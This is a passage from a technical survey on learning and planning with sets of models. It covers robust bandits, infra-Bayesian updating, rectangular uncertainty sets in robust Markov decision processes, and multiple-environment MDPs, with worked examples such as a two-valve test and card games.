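In a *bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm she chose. The standard version allows any average reward between 0 and 1 for each arm. Averaging two lists of such rewards gives another list of the same kind, so the model set is convex and an adversary gains nothing from mixing. With k arms the coefficient is at most k/γ, and the regret is at most about √(kT log k) even if the rewards change every round. The model set is also convex if the arms are points in space and rewards are a linear or convex function of position, because averages of linear functions are linear and averages of convex functions are convex. The coin game did lose something because its set had only two members and did not include their averages.

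Mixing does far more damage in a *Markov decision process*, where each action changes the state of a system and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A process is *tabular* if it has finitely many states and actions. The learner plays episodes of H steps, and her decision in each round is a policy for a whole episode. If the same unknown process holds throughout, her regret is at most √T times a factor that is polynomial in H, the number of states S and the number of actions k. A mixture draws a process at the start of each episode and hides which one it is. The result is generally not a Markov decision process, because earlier steps give clues about which process is running. For the hull, Foster and colleagues show that the coefficient is at least

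k^min(S−1, H) / (24γ)

for large enough γ, which implies regret that is exponential in the smaller of S − 1 and H.

Their construction adapts one that Kwon and others published in 2021 for such mixtures. A small version has ten buttons, three steps and a secret sequence of three buttons. There are three machines, and each either continues to the next step or stops early, depending on whether the learner presses the right button:

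| Machine | Step 1, right button | Step 1, wrong button | Step 2, right button | Step 2, wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continues | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| 2 | Stops | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| 3 | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |

At the end of the episode, every machine pays 1 with probability 1/2, except that machine 1 pays 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ if all three buttons were right.

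If the learner always faces machine 1, she can try the buttons one at a time. The machine continues only if she presses the right one, so she needs at most 20 episodes to find the first two right buttons. She then compares the rewards of the ten buttons for the last step. Machines 2 and 3 give the same average reward whichever buttons she presses, so she has no regret with them.

Now let an adversary pick one of the three machines at random for each episode:

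1. At the first step, two of the three machines continue if she presses the right button, and two of the three continue if she presses a wrong one.
2. At the second step, two machines are still possible after either choice, and exactly one of them continues whichever button she presses.
3. So whether the machine continues or stops carries no information about the buttons. The only clue is the final reward, which has probability 1/2 + Δ/3 after the secret sequence and 1/2 after any of the other 999.

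The learner therefore has to search 1,000 sequences as if they were unrelated arms. With k buttons and K steps the construction uses K machines with K + 1 states and has k^K sequences. (The paper's printed transition rule has machines 2 and 3 penalize the right button one step later than in the table. The first button would then affect the chance of continuing, so the argument needs the earlier step.)

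The problem remains tractable if the transitions between states are known and fixed and only the rewards change. Mixing transition rules causes the difficulty, because one machine's behaviour can then hide another's.

The information ratio, another measure of how hard a learning problem is, doesn't distinguish a fixed machine from a changing one. It compares the learner's expected loss with what she learns about the best decision, under the least favourable prior. Foster and colleagues prove that a version of it has the same value for a model set and its hull, and that this value matches the hull's decision-estimation coefficient up to constant factors in γ.

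### Robust bandits

Part of an environment often stays the same while another part changes unpredictably. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) describes a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the third road and the average combined number to the beach and cinema are fixed but unknown. How residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema may vary from day to day with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Modelling the traffic with a single distribution would assume that this split is fixed too, while treating it as the choice of an arbitrary adversary would ignore the two fixed averages.

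Kosoy called problems of this kind imprecise bandits, and later work calls them *robust bandits*. There is a list of hypotheses, and each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. One hypothesis h* is true throughout. In each round the learner picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it, which determines her reward. Let v_h(x) be the lower expectation of the reward from arm x under h, and let V_h be the largest v_h(x) over all arms. The regret after T rounds is

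T · V_h* − E[total reward].

The benchmark is therefore the average reward that someone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. In the traffic example, a hypothesis is a pair of fixed totals, and the adversary chooses how to divide the trips.

Requiring each credal set to be convex is harmless, because within a hypothesis the adversary chooses again in every round and so can produce any mixture. The hypotheses stay separate because the adversary can't switch between them. The setting therefore combines dynamic uncertainty within a hypothesis with static uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

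An example with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1 shows why it matters to keep the hypotheses apart. Under hypothesis 1, arm 1 has a mean reward of at least 0.6 in every round, while arm 2's mean reward is at most 0.4 and may be 0. Under hypothesis 2, the arms are swapped. Someone who knows the true hypothesis can guarantee a mean reward of 0.6 per round.

| What the learner allows for | Average reward she can guarantee |
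|---|---|
| One hypothesis holds throughout | About 0.6 |
| The hypothesis may change every round | 0.3 |
| Each arm may pay anything in its own hull | 0 |

In the first case she can test arm 1 for 500 rounds, keep it if its average reward is at least 0.5, and otherwise switch permanently to arm 2. Even if the adversary varies the rewards within the true hypothesis, she picks the wrong arm with probability at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The test lowers her total reward by at most 300, and only if arm 1 is the bad one. Her average reward is therefore at least about 0.57 over 10,000 rounds and more than 0.599 over a million.

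If the hypothesis may change every round, the test gives no information about later rounds. Choosing between the arms with equal probability then gives the best guarantee, earning at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average whichever hypothesis holds. No strategy can guarantee more, because an adversary could pick the hypothesis by tossing a fair coin, and then each arm would earn 0.3 on average.

Taking a separate hull for each arm is even worse. Arm 1's mean reward is between 0.6 and 1 under one hypothesis and between 0 and 0.4 under the other, so its hull runs from 0 to 1, as does arm 2's. These hulls allow both arms to have a mean reward of 0 in the same round, which neither hypothesis allows. The guarantee is then 0, and every strategy has zero or negative regret against it, so low regret means little.

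The worst-case rule would also lead the learner to test the arms here, if she applied it to complete strategies for all the rounds. Both hypotheses have the same value, 0.6, so a strategy with low regret under both also has a high worst case. If we add a third hypothesis, under which both arms may pay 0 throughout, no strategy can guarantee a positive total, and the worst-case rule no longer favors testing the arms over playing arm 1 forever. Low regret still requires her to earn close to 0.6 a round under the first two hypotheses, because regret under each hypothesis is measured against that hypothesis's own value.

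### Regret rates and computation

With finitely many arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits also solve robust bandits. Under the true hypothesis, one arm earns at least V_h* on average in every round whatever the adversary does, so the best single arm in hindsight earns at least that much. The Exp3 algorithm, which plays arms with probabilities that grow with their estimated past rewards, therefore has regret of about √(kT) with k arms over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

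With infinitely many arms, such as all possible timings of traffic lights, the hypotheses need some structure. Kosoy requires each credal set to consist of all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. Her algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far, picks the one with the highest value, and plays its best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the list substantially. Regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, with a multiplier that depends on the number of unknown parameters and equations but not on the number of arms. If a clear gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only logarithmically.

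Kosoy's equations exclude hypotheses like those in the two-arm example, which are inequalities on the average reward. She warns that simple problems of that form often have poor regret bounds. The two-arm example avoids this because it has so few arms.

These bounds are in terms of rounds and don't cover the time needed to compute each choice. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a learner that runs in polynomial time for one class of problems. In this class, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. The learner has regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that is the known limit.

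The learner represents what she knows by an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains the combinations of arms and average outcomes that she already considers possible. A simple version works in blocks of n rounds:

1. Choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward among the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and play it for the whole block.
2. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so this can happen only about log n times.
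3. Otherwise the arm has paid nearly as much as the learner hoped, with a loss of at most about 1/√n a round.

The total regret is about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest, of order T^(2/3), when n is near T^(2/3). The improved version reduces the regret to √T by checking the average after every round and ending a block as soon as the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with the ellipsoid, so it doesn't waste a full block on a bad arm. Neither version needs to identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary never uses some of his freedom, the learner never finds out about it, but this doesn't increase her regret.

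Some small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This is discouraging, because the probability distributions over finitely many outcomes form a simplex. Letting the arms form a simplex does not make the problem hard, since only the corners matter and Exp3 can choose among them, but letting them form a general polytope does. So does using equations that involve products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

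In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy with that knowledge, but learning is still hard. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended robust bandits to a setting that includes tabular reinforcement learning. They bound regret but not computing time.

### Updating with an offset

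Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, also gives a rule for updating a set of models. Conditioning each model separately ignores how well each one predicted the data, and it can lead someone who follows the worst-case rule to abandon a plan that the same rule recommended earlier.

The doctor's plan to choose the treatment according to the weather is an example. Without the fee, both experts give the plan a 0.56 probability of success, so it is the best option under the worst-case rule. But once the doctor sees that the day is sunny, each treatment has a worst-case success probability of 0.4, so the rule gives no reason to follow the plan and choose treatment 2.

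*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the remedy. Each member of the set is an *affine measure*, made up of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Under this measure, a payoff f has the value λE_μ(f) + b. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the update removes their probability from the measure and adds the payoff expected from them to the offset. For the doctor on a sunny day, the offset is the probability that it would have been cloudy and treatment 1 would have worked.

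| On a sunny day | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (probability of sun) | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Offset | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | |
| Treatment 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.48 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.56 | 0.56 |

The doctor now gives treatment 2, as planned. The scales also reflect that expert 2 predicted the sun better than expert 1. A final step shifts and rescales all the values so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the order of the values.

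The update keeps the doctor consistent with the plan but doesn't improve the plan in either expert's view. Representing a gap between models doesn't help either, because adding mixtures of affine measures to the set never changes the worst case. The paper's implementation therefore stores only the corners of each set. Separate hypotheses are useful to such an agent because each one describes a whole history, such as "coin A throughout".

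### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

The paper reports a small implementation for problems without changing states. As a check, it gives an infra-Bayesian agent a single affine measure that contains the same hypotheses and prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents' curves are identical in four two-armed bandits.

In the next experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 a round. At worst, its expected reward is 0.3 a round below that of the better arm, while an agent that always plays arm 1 can fall 0.5 below. However, the Bayesian agents in the comparison are certain that each probability is at a particular end of its range. The paper acknowledges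 that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. It also notes that the infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here, and would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards.

Another test is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains 1. The agent acts optimally, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is lower. The agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this test also involves no learning.

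The trap experiment does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm that currently looks best.

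| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the Bayesian agent's beliefs, barely helps when the prior is wrong, and catastrophes occur in 64.5% of runs. In worlds that are mostly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raises its median regret to about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

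The paper doesn't give the number of rounds or the chance of catastrophe, but its regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance per pull. The trapped arm would then lose 9.6 a round compared with the other arm, and avoiding the better arm in a safe world would give up 0.4. A Bayesian who knows which arm has the higher reward in a safe world should therefore avoid it whenever she gives the risky world a probability above 0.4/10, or 4%. The wrong prior of 1% is just low enough to lead to disaster, and a prior of 5% would have made her as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

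The agent's regret in safe worlds has the same cause as the problem with the third hypothesis in the two-arm example. The risky world has a much lower worst case than the safe one, so it determines every choice, and pulling the safer arm never reveals whether the other one is trapped. The paper states that its regret bounds remain linear in the number of rounds, whereas learners for robust bandits bring the average loss per round down to zero. The implementation also handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. The trap experiment always includes the true world among the agent's hypotheses, so it doesn't test the case that motivates infra-Bayesianism, in which no hypothesis describes the world completely.

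## Planning when the true model stays fixed

Someone who plays many rounds can accept losing a few while she finds out which hypothesis is true. A planner often has only one run, so her plan itself has to include any test she needs. The most common way of planning with a set of models gives no value to finding out which model is true, even when an easy test would settle it.

The framework for such problems, including the button game, is the Markov decision process. Its *transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state given the current state and action, and a model here is a full list of them. A *policy* determines an action, possibly a random one, for every situation in a run. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state, while a general policy can also use the history of the run. If a planner knows the transition probabilities, the best memoryless policy does as well as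 any general policy, and standard methods find it quickly.

### Two valves and a test

An operator can relieve the pressure in a tank through valve A or valve B. One of them is safe, but she doesn't know which. Her reward is 1 for opening the safe valve, 0 for opening the other, and 0.6 for leaving both closed. Before she decides, she can press a test button that lights lamp A if valve A is safe and lamp B if valve B is safe. Pressing it reduces her reward by 0.1.

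There are two models, "A is safe" and "B is safe". The last column of the table shows what each plan earns if we average the two models' transition probabilities with equal weights.

| Plan | A is safe | B is safe | Lower expectation | Averaged transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave both closed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test, then open the valve shown | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

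If the operator keeps the two models separate, testing guarantees 0.9. No plan guarantees more, because none earns more than 0.9 on average when the two models are equally likely.

In the averaged process, the test lights lamp A with probability 1/2, since it does so with probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other. With lamp A lit, opening either valve succeeds with probability 1/2, for the same reason, so the lamp gives no information about the valves. No plan earns more than 0.6 in this process, and leaving both valves closed earns 0.6 under every model. Adding the averaged process to the set therefore lowers the best guarantee from 0.9 to 0.6.

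If we give model A weight λ instead of 1/2, the lamp indicates a working valve with probability λ² + (1 − λ)². This is 1 when λ is 0 or 1 and falls to 1/2 at λ = 1/2. A single gamble always reaches its lower expectation at a corner of the hull, but the testing plan does worst halfway between the two models. The plan depends on the unknown model at both the lamp and the valve, so its value contains products of transition probabilities, as does the value of a bet that two tosses of a coin differ.

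There is another way to mix the models, and it does no harm. Fix a policy π. Each model then gives a probability distribution over whole runs, and we can mix these distributions. If R(π, P) is the expected reward of π under model P, the mixture with weight w on model A has expected reward

wR(π, A) + (1 − w)R(π, B),

which is never below the smaller of R(π, A) and R(π, B). The guarantee of every policy therefore stays the same, and so does the best guarantee. Mixing whole runs describes somebody who decides at random, before the start, which valve will be safe. The lamp is still right every time, and testing still earns 0.9. (In the button game, mixing whole processes did do harm, but there a new machine could appear in every episode and the learner needed to carry what she had learned from one episode to the next.)

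### A choice that comes round again

The valve problem loses its best plan because two states, the start and the lit lamp, depend on the same unknown. The same thing can happen with one uncertain state if the process returns to it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with a start state and two actions. One action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and from either state the process returns to the start. The planner doesn't know which action leads to the good state, but it is the same action every time.

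A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, a planner who knows the good action earns a total of 4.74. A memoryless policy can do no better than toss a fair coin at every visit, which earns 2.37 on average. A planner with memory can toss a coin once, then repeat the action if it worked and switch if it didn't. This earns 4.29 on average whichever action is good, because she guesses only on the first visit.

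Suppose we now add every mixture of the two models. One mixture sends both actions to the good state with probability 1/2, so every policy earns 2.37 under it and memory does not help. The added mixtures do not change the worst-case value of a policy that tosses a coin at every visit. Grand-Clément points out that this is typical. For sets like this one, taking the convex hull does not change the worst-case value of a given memoryless policy, but it can change the answer when the planner chooses among all policies.

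### Rectangular sets

A set of models is *s-rectangular* if the transition probabilities out of each state vary independently of those out of the others, so that using one model from the set in some states and another in the rest gives a model that is also in the set. A set is *sa-rectangular* if the probabilities for each action in a state vary independently too. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with three unknown probabilities, two for different actions in one state and the third for another state. If each can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is sa-rectangular. If one action's probability must be twice the other's, the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also match, the set is not rectangular.

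The *rectangular closure* of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the valve problem, the s-rectangular closure includes a process that follows model A at the start state and model B at the lamp states, so lamp A lights but valve B is safe. The testing plan earns −0.1 under this process, although it earns 0.9 under both original models.

In Grand-Clément's example, only the transitions from the start state are uncertain, so the original set is s-rectangular. It isn't sa-rectangular, because the two actions have opposite effects in every model in the set. The sa-rectangular closure includes a process in which both actions lead to the bad state.

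| Models allowed in the returning process | Best guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| The two original models | 4.29 |
| All their mixtures | 2.37 |
| The sa-rectangular closure | 0 |

A *robust Markov decision process* is a decision process with a set of models, in which the planner wants the policy with the highest lower expectation. The usual method of solving one is dynamic programming, which computes a value v(s) for each state s from the values of the states that can follow it:

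v(s) = max over π, min over P in M, of Σ π(a) P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)], summed over actions a and next states s′.

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and r is the immediate reward. The equation takes the minimum separately in each state, so the worst model can differ from state to state.

For the valves, the calculation works backwards from the lamps. If lamp A is lit, opening valve A is worth 1 under model A and 0 under model B, and opening valve B is worth the reverse. The best guarantee is therefore 0.6, from leaving both valves closed. The same holds if lamp B is lit, so testing is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Leaving both valves closed at the start is worth 0.6, so the calculation gives that as the best choice. We added no mixtures, but the method still misses the best plan because it includes model B when lamp A is lit, even though lamp A never lights under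 model B.

This happens with any set that is not rectangular. Dynamic programming then solves the problem for the set's rectangular closure (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*). The resulting value is only a bound on the correct one, and the resulting policy is too cautious.

### Why no other sets work

*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming gives the correct worst-case value of a fixed memoryless policy for all rewards, discount factors and starting points. Grand-Clément's later notes prove a version of this result for choosing the best policy.

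In the simplest case, the process starts in a random state, the planner acts once, and later rewards don't count. The correct lower expectation uses one model for all starting states, while dynamic programming finds the worst model for each state separately and averages the results. The two numbers agree only if a single model is worst in every state, a condition that Grand-Clément and colleagues call *simultaneous solvability*. If the set's convex hull is not rectangular, the hull's rectangular closure contains a model outside the hull. The separating gamble from the correspondence theorem then gives rewards for which the two numbers differ.

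The condition therefore applies to the hull, not the set. For example, a process with two states and one action has four deterministic models, since each state can lead to either state 1 or state 2. The set of these four models is rectangular. Adding their even mixture breaks rectangularity, but dynamic programming still works because the mixture is never the only worst model, whatever the rewards.

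Some other sets work if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. In *r-rectangular* sets, for example, the transition probabilities are fixed blends of a few unknown distributions that vary independently. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that in this case some rectangular set gives every memoryless policy the same worst-case value as the original set does. The r-rectangular set may describe the evidence better, but it doesn't change how those policies are assessed.

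Another example of Grand-Clément's shows that a table of state values leaves out how payoffs in different states are linked. A process starts in state 1 or state 2, and the same unknown number p, from 0 to 1, governs both. In state 1 the best action earns 1 − p on average. In state 2 the planner can decline a bet and earn nothing, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average. If the process is certain to start in state 2, she should decline, because p might be 0. If both starts are equally likely, always declining earns 0 on average if p is 1, and always accepting earns 0 on average if p is 0. Accepting with probability 1/2 earns 0.25 on average whatever p is, because the bet earns more as state 1 earns less.

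The best action in state 2 thus depends on the probability that the process started in another state, much as the doctor hedged between two experts in the weather plan. The set here is convex, so missing mixtures do not cause this dependence. Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only closed convex sets that always have a policy that is best for every starting distribution.

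### When a changing model does no extra harm

Dynamic programming on a rectangular set allows for dynamic uncertainty, in which an adversary can choose a new model at every step. Many planners instead face static uncertainty, in which the model stays fixed. According to *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024), Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that the two have the same solution if the set is rectangular and the planner considers only memoryless policies.

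If the planner fixes a memoryless policy, the adversary gains nothing from being able to change the model between steps. Grand-Clément shows this by treating the adversary's problem as a Markov decision process with the original states, where the actions in each state are the transition probabilities available there. The adversary can choose these independently for each state because the set of models is rectangular. Like any decision maker with a known process, he has a best policy that is memoryless and doesn't randomize, and such a policy is a single model used at every step.

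This argument fails if the planner uses memory. In the returning process, she can guarantee 4.29 if the good action stays the same, but only 2.37 if the adversary can choose it again at each visit. He has to choose before he sees her action, because otherwise he could send her to the bad state every time. Suilen and colleagues point out that work on s-rectangular sets often leaves this assumption implicit. Zouitine and colleagues add that the best policy under static uncertainty may need memory, and that finding it is NP-hard in general.

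If the set is convex as well as s-rectangular, some memoryless policy is optimal among all policies. By Iyengar's result, it does equally well against a model that changes. Once the missing mixtures are added, the planner gains nothing from memory or from knowing that the model is fixed, because the model could be one from which she can learn nothing, such as the process in which both actions lead to the good state half the time.

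Zouitine and colleagues use the equivalence to plan for a rectangular set by solving a series of ordinary problems. Their method collects a list of bad models, solves each one separately, and scores every action by its lowest optimal value on the list. They note that the list itself is not rectangular. The valve problem is outside the method's intended use, and the scores there are misleading. Testing scores 0.9 at the start, since someone who knew the model would earn 0.9 after testing. But with lamp A lit, opening valve A scores 0, because it earns 0 under model B, while leaving both valves closed scores 0.6. A planner who followed the scores would run the test, ignore the lamp, leave both valves closed and earn 0.5. To benefit from the test, she has to remember which models it has ruled out.

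### Multiple-environment decision processes

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced a framework that keeps the models separate. A *multiple-environment Markov decision process* is a finite list of decision processes, called environments, with the same states and actions. One environment holds for the whole run, and the planner wants a single policy with a guarantee in all of them. The motivating case is a treatment guideline that must work for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart in advance. Raskin and Sankur observe that methods which let the transition probabilities vary independently at each step don't use what can be learned from the history, so their guarantees are pessimistic.

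Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate the framework with a 52-card pack with one card missing. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes, or end the game by naming the missing card. There are 52 environments, one for each possible missing card. If she keeps looking until she has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average, she can name the missing one and win with probability 1.

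If we average the transition probabilities of the 52 environments, every card appears with probability 1/52 at each look, and every guess is right with probability 1/52. The player learns nothing from looking, and the best chance of guessing right that she can guarantee falls from 100% to about 2%.

In a second game the pack has an extra copy of one card, and she must name the duplicate. The card she sees most often is probably the right answer, and 2,700 looks bring the chance of error below 1%. More looks reduce it further, but it never reaches zero, because any sequence of cards is possible in every environment. Chatterjee and colleagues call the first game *almost-sure winning*, since one strategy wins with probability 1, and the second only *limit-sure winning*, since for every ε > 0 some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − ε. With a single known process and goals of this kind,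 the two notions coincide. They differ here because seeing a card in the first game rules out the environment where that card is missing, while observations in the second game only make environments more or less likely.

In both games the player has to remember what she has seen. Raskin and Sankur show that with two environments, the memory needed to win with probability 1 − ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), but it also grows as the inverse square of the smallest difference between the environments' probabilities. Sometimes no finite memory is enough for the best result. In one example, the player collects samples until chance ends the sampling, and then has to act on a guess about the environment. The best rule compares the probabilities of the whole sequence of samples under the two environments. Sequences can be arbitrarily long, so any policy with finite memory eventually responds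 the same way to two sequences that require different guesses.

The operator of the valves may also need to randomize. If she had no test and could not leave both valves closed, opening either one would succeed in one environment and fail in the other. Only a fair coin toss between them would give her a 1/2 chance of success in both environments.

### Tracking the environments that remain

The planner can make dynamic programming work again by adding her knowledge to the state. The state "lamp A is lit" becomes "lamp A is lit and only model A is possible". Opening valve A is worth 1 in that state, so testing is worth 0.9. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which is about dynamic programming on the original states.

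van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, use this construction to decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment. They label each state with the set of environments that could have produced the run so far. The labels multiply quickly, and twenty environments have about a million possible subsets. But an environment that an observation has ruled out never becomes possible again, so along any run the set can shrink at most as many times as there are environments. Their algorithm works through the sets recursively and stores only a small part of the construction at any time. The policy itself can need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

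Success with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible in each environment, not on their exact probabilities. The duplicate-card game is harder because no observation rules out a model. After a preprocessing step, Chatterjee and colleagues can still reduce near-certain success to questions about certain success.

A multiple-environment process resembles a *partially observable* decision process, where the planner sees only part of the state. The hidden part is the identity of the environment, which never changes. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, and van der Vegt and colleagues treat multiple-environment processes as a special case of partially observable ones. Chatterjee and colleagues disagree, because a partially observable process attaches probabilities to the hidden part, whereas here an adversary picks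 the environment. This difference doesn't matter for success with probability 1, since a policy that succeeds with probability 1 under positive weights on all environments does so in each of them. It matters for lower probabilities, because the planner may need to randomize in a multiple-environment process but never in a partially observable one.

### What each representation costs

Computer scientists classify such problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the input size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE and are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. EXPTIME-complete problems provably require exponential time, and no algorithm solves every instance of an undecidable problem. The table gives the known results for reaching a target state.

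| Goal, in every environment | Two environments | Any number of environments | Partially observable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some chance of success | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Success with probability 1 | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Success with probability as near 1 as desired | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Success above a threshold, within a margin of error | NP-hard, but decidable | NP-hard, but decidable | Undecidable |

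Guaranteeing some chance of success is easy because the planner can pick an environment at random and follow a policy that might succeed there. Suilen extends the PSPACE result for certain success to much richer goals, such as visiting some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. For any fixed number of environments, deciding whether certain or near-certain success is achievable takes polynomial time. The results for thresholds are much weaker. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm approximates the best achievable probability, but its memory use grows doubly exponentially. Suilen also reports that maximizing expected reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete for a list of environments, as it is for partially observable processes.

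Planning takes far less computation when the set is rectangular. Li and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method for finding a near-optimal memoryless policy when the set is s-rectangular and described by linear and convex quadratic constraints. For convex sets that are not rectangular, just evaluating a given memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if the set is a polyhedron.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this by Joel Goh and colleagues, which turns the problem of finding a round trip through every city into an evaluation problem. A traveller moves at random among n cities along existing roads and earns 1 whenever she is in her home city. The adversary chooses the probabilities of her moves, but for each city, the probabilities of moving there from all the cities must sum to 1. This constraint links the probabilities in different cities, so the set isn't rectangular. It also implies that she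 returns home after at most n steps on average. Her discounted total is as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if some round trip visits every city once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard, so the evaluation is too, even though the traveller makes no choices.

With a finite list of models, the difficulty is in finding a good policy. Evaluating a memoryless policy only requires solving one system of linear equations per model, however the models relate to each other. Taking the convex hull of the transition probabilities without making the set rectangular is a poor compromise, because it discards the information that distinguishes the models and also makes evaluation hard.

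When such a set is unavoidable, Li and colleagues offer a slow randomized method that can evaluate a policy to any accuracy, and a faster one whose error grows with the set's distance from rectangularity. Their method for improving policies searches only memoryless ones, so it would not find the plan that tosses a coin once and remembers the result.

### Cautious answers and hidden plans

A rectangular closure contains every original model, so the guarantee it gives a policy is always valid, but that guarantee may be too low for reasons unrelated to learning. Li and colleagues note that when planners estimate transition probabilities from data, the smallest confidence regions are ellipsoids, which limit the errors in all states jointly. Suppose the squares of ten errors add up to at most 1. The errors then add up to at most √10, or about 3.2, but the rectangular closure allows all ten to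 equal 1 at once, for a sum of 10. A planner who uses the closure therefore overstates the possible damage by a factor of about three.

In two cases the closure and its mixtures cost nothing:

- The model can really change between steps, and independently in each state. If somebody could swap the valves after the lamp lit, the test would be worthless and leaving both closed would be the right plan.
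- The set is already rectangular and no run visits an uncertain state more than once. The expected reward is then linear in each state's transition probabilities taken separately, so its minimum over the hull occurs at an original model, even for policies with memory.

The closure can lower the guarantee because a plan may encounter the same fixed unknown twice. The encounters may be in different states, as with the lamp and the valve, or in the same state at different times, as with the pack of cards. If the plan gains nothing by using the first encounter to prepare for the second, the closure can still give the right answer. Suppose that leaving the valves closed yields d and testing reduces the payoff by c, with c at most 1/2. The operator can guarantee the larger of d and 1 − c with the two separate models, and the larger of d and 1/2 with the closure. If d is at least 1 − c, the operator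 shouldn't test anyway, and both guarantees equal d.

Otherwise the effect depends on the expected payoff the operator requires. With d = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the best plan under the closure is to leave both valves closed. If she needs at least 0.5, this plan is acceptable, and using the closure lowers her expected payoff by only 0.3. If she needs at least 0.8, no plan is acceptable under the closure, although testing would give her 0.9 whichever valve is safe.

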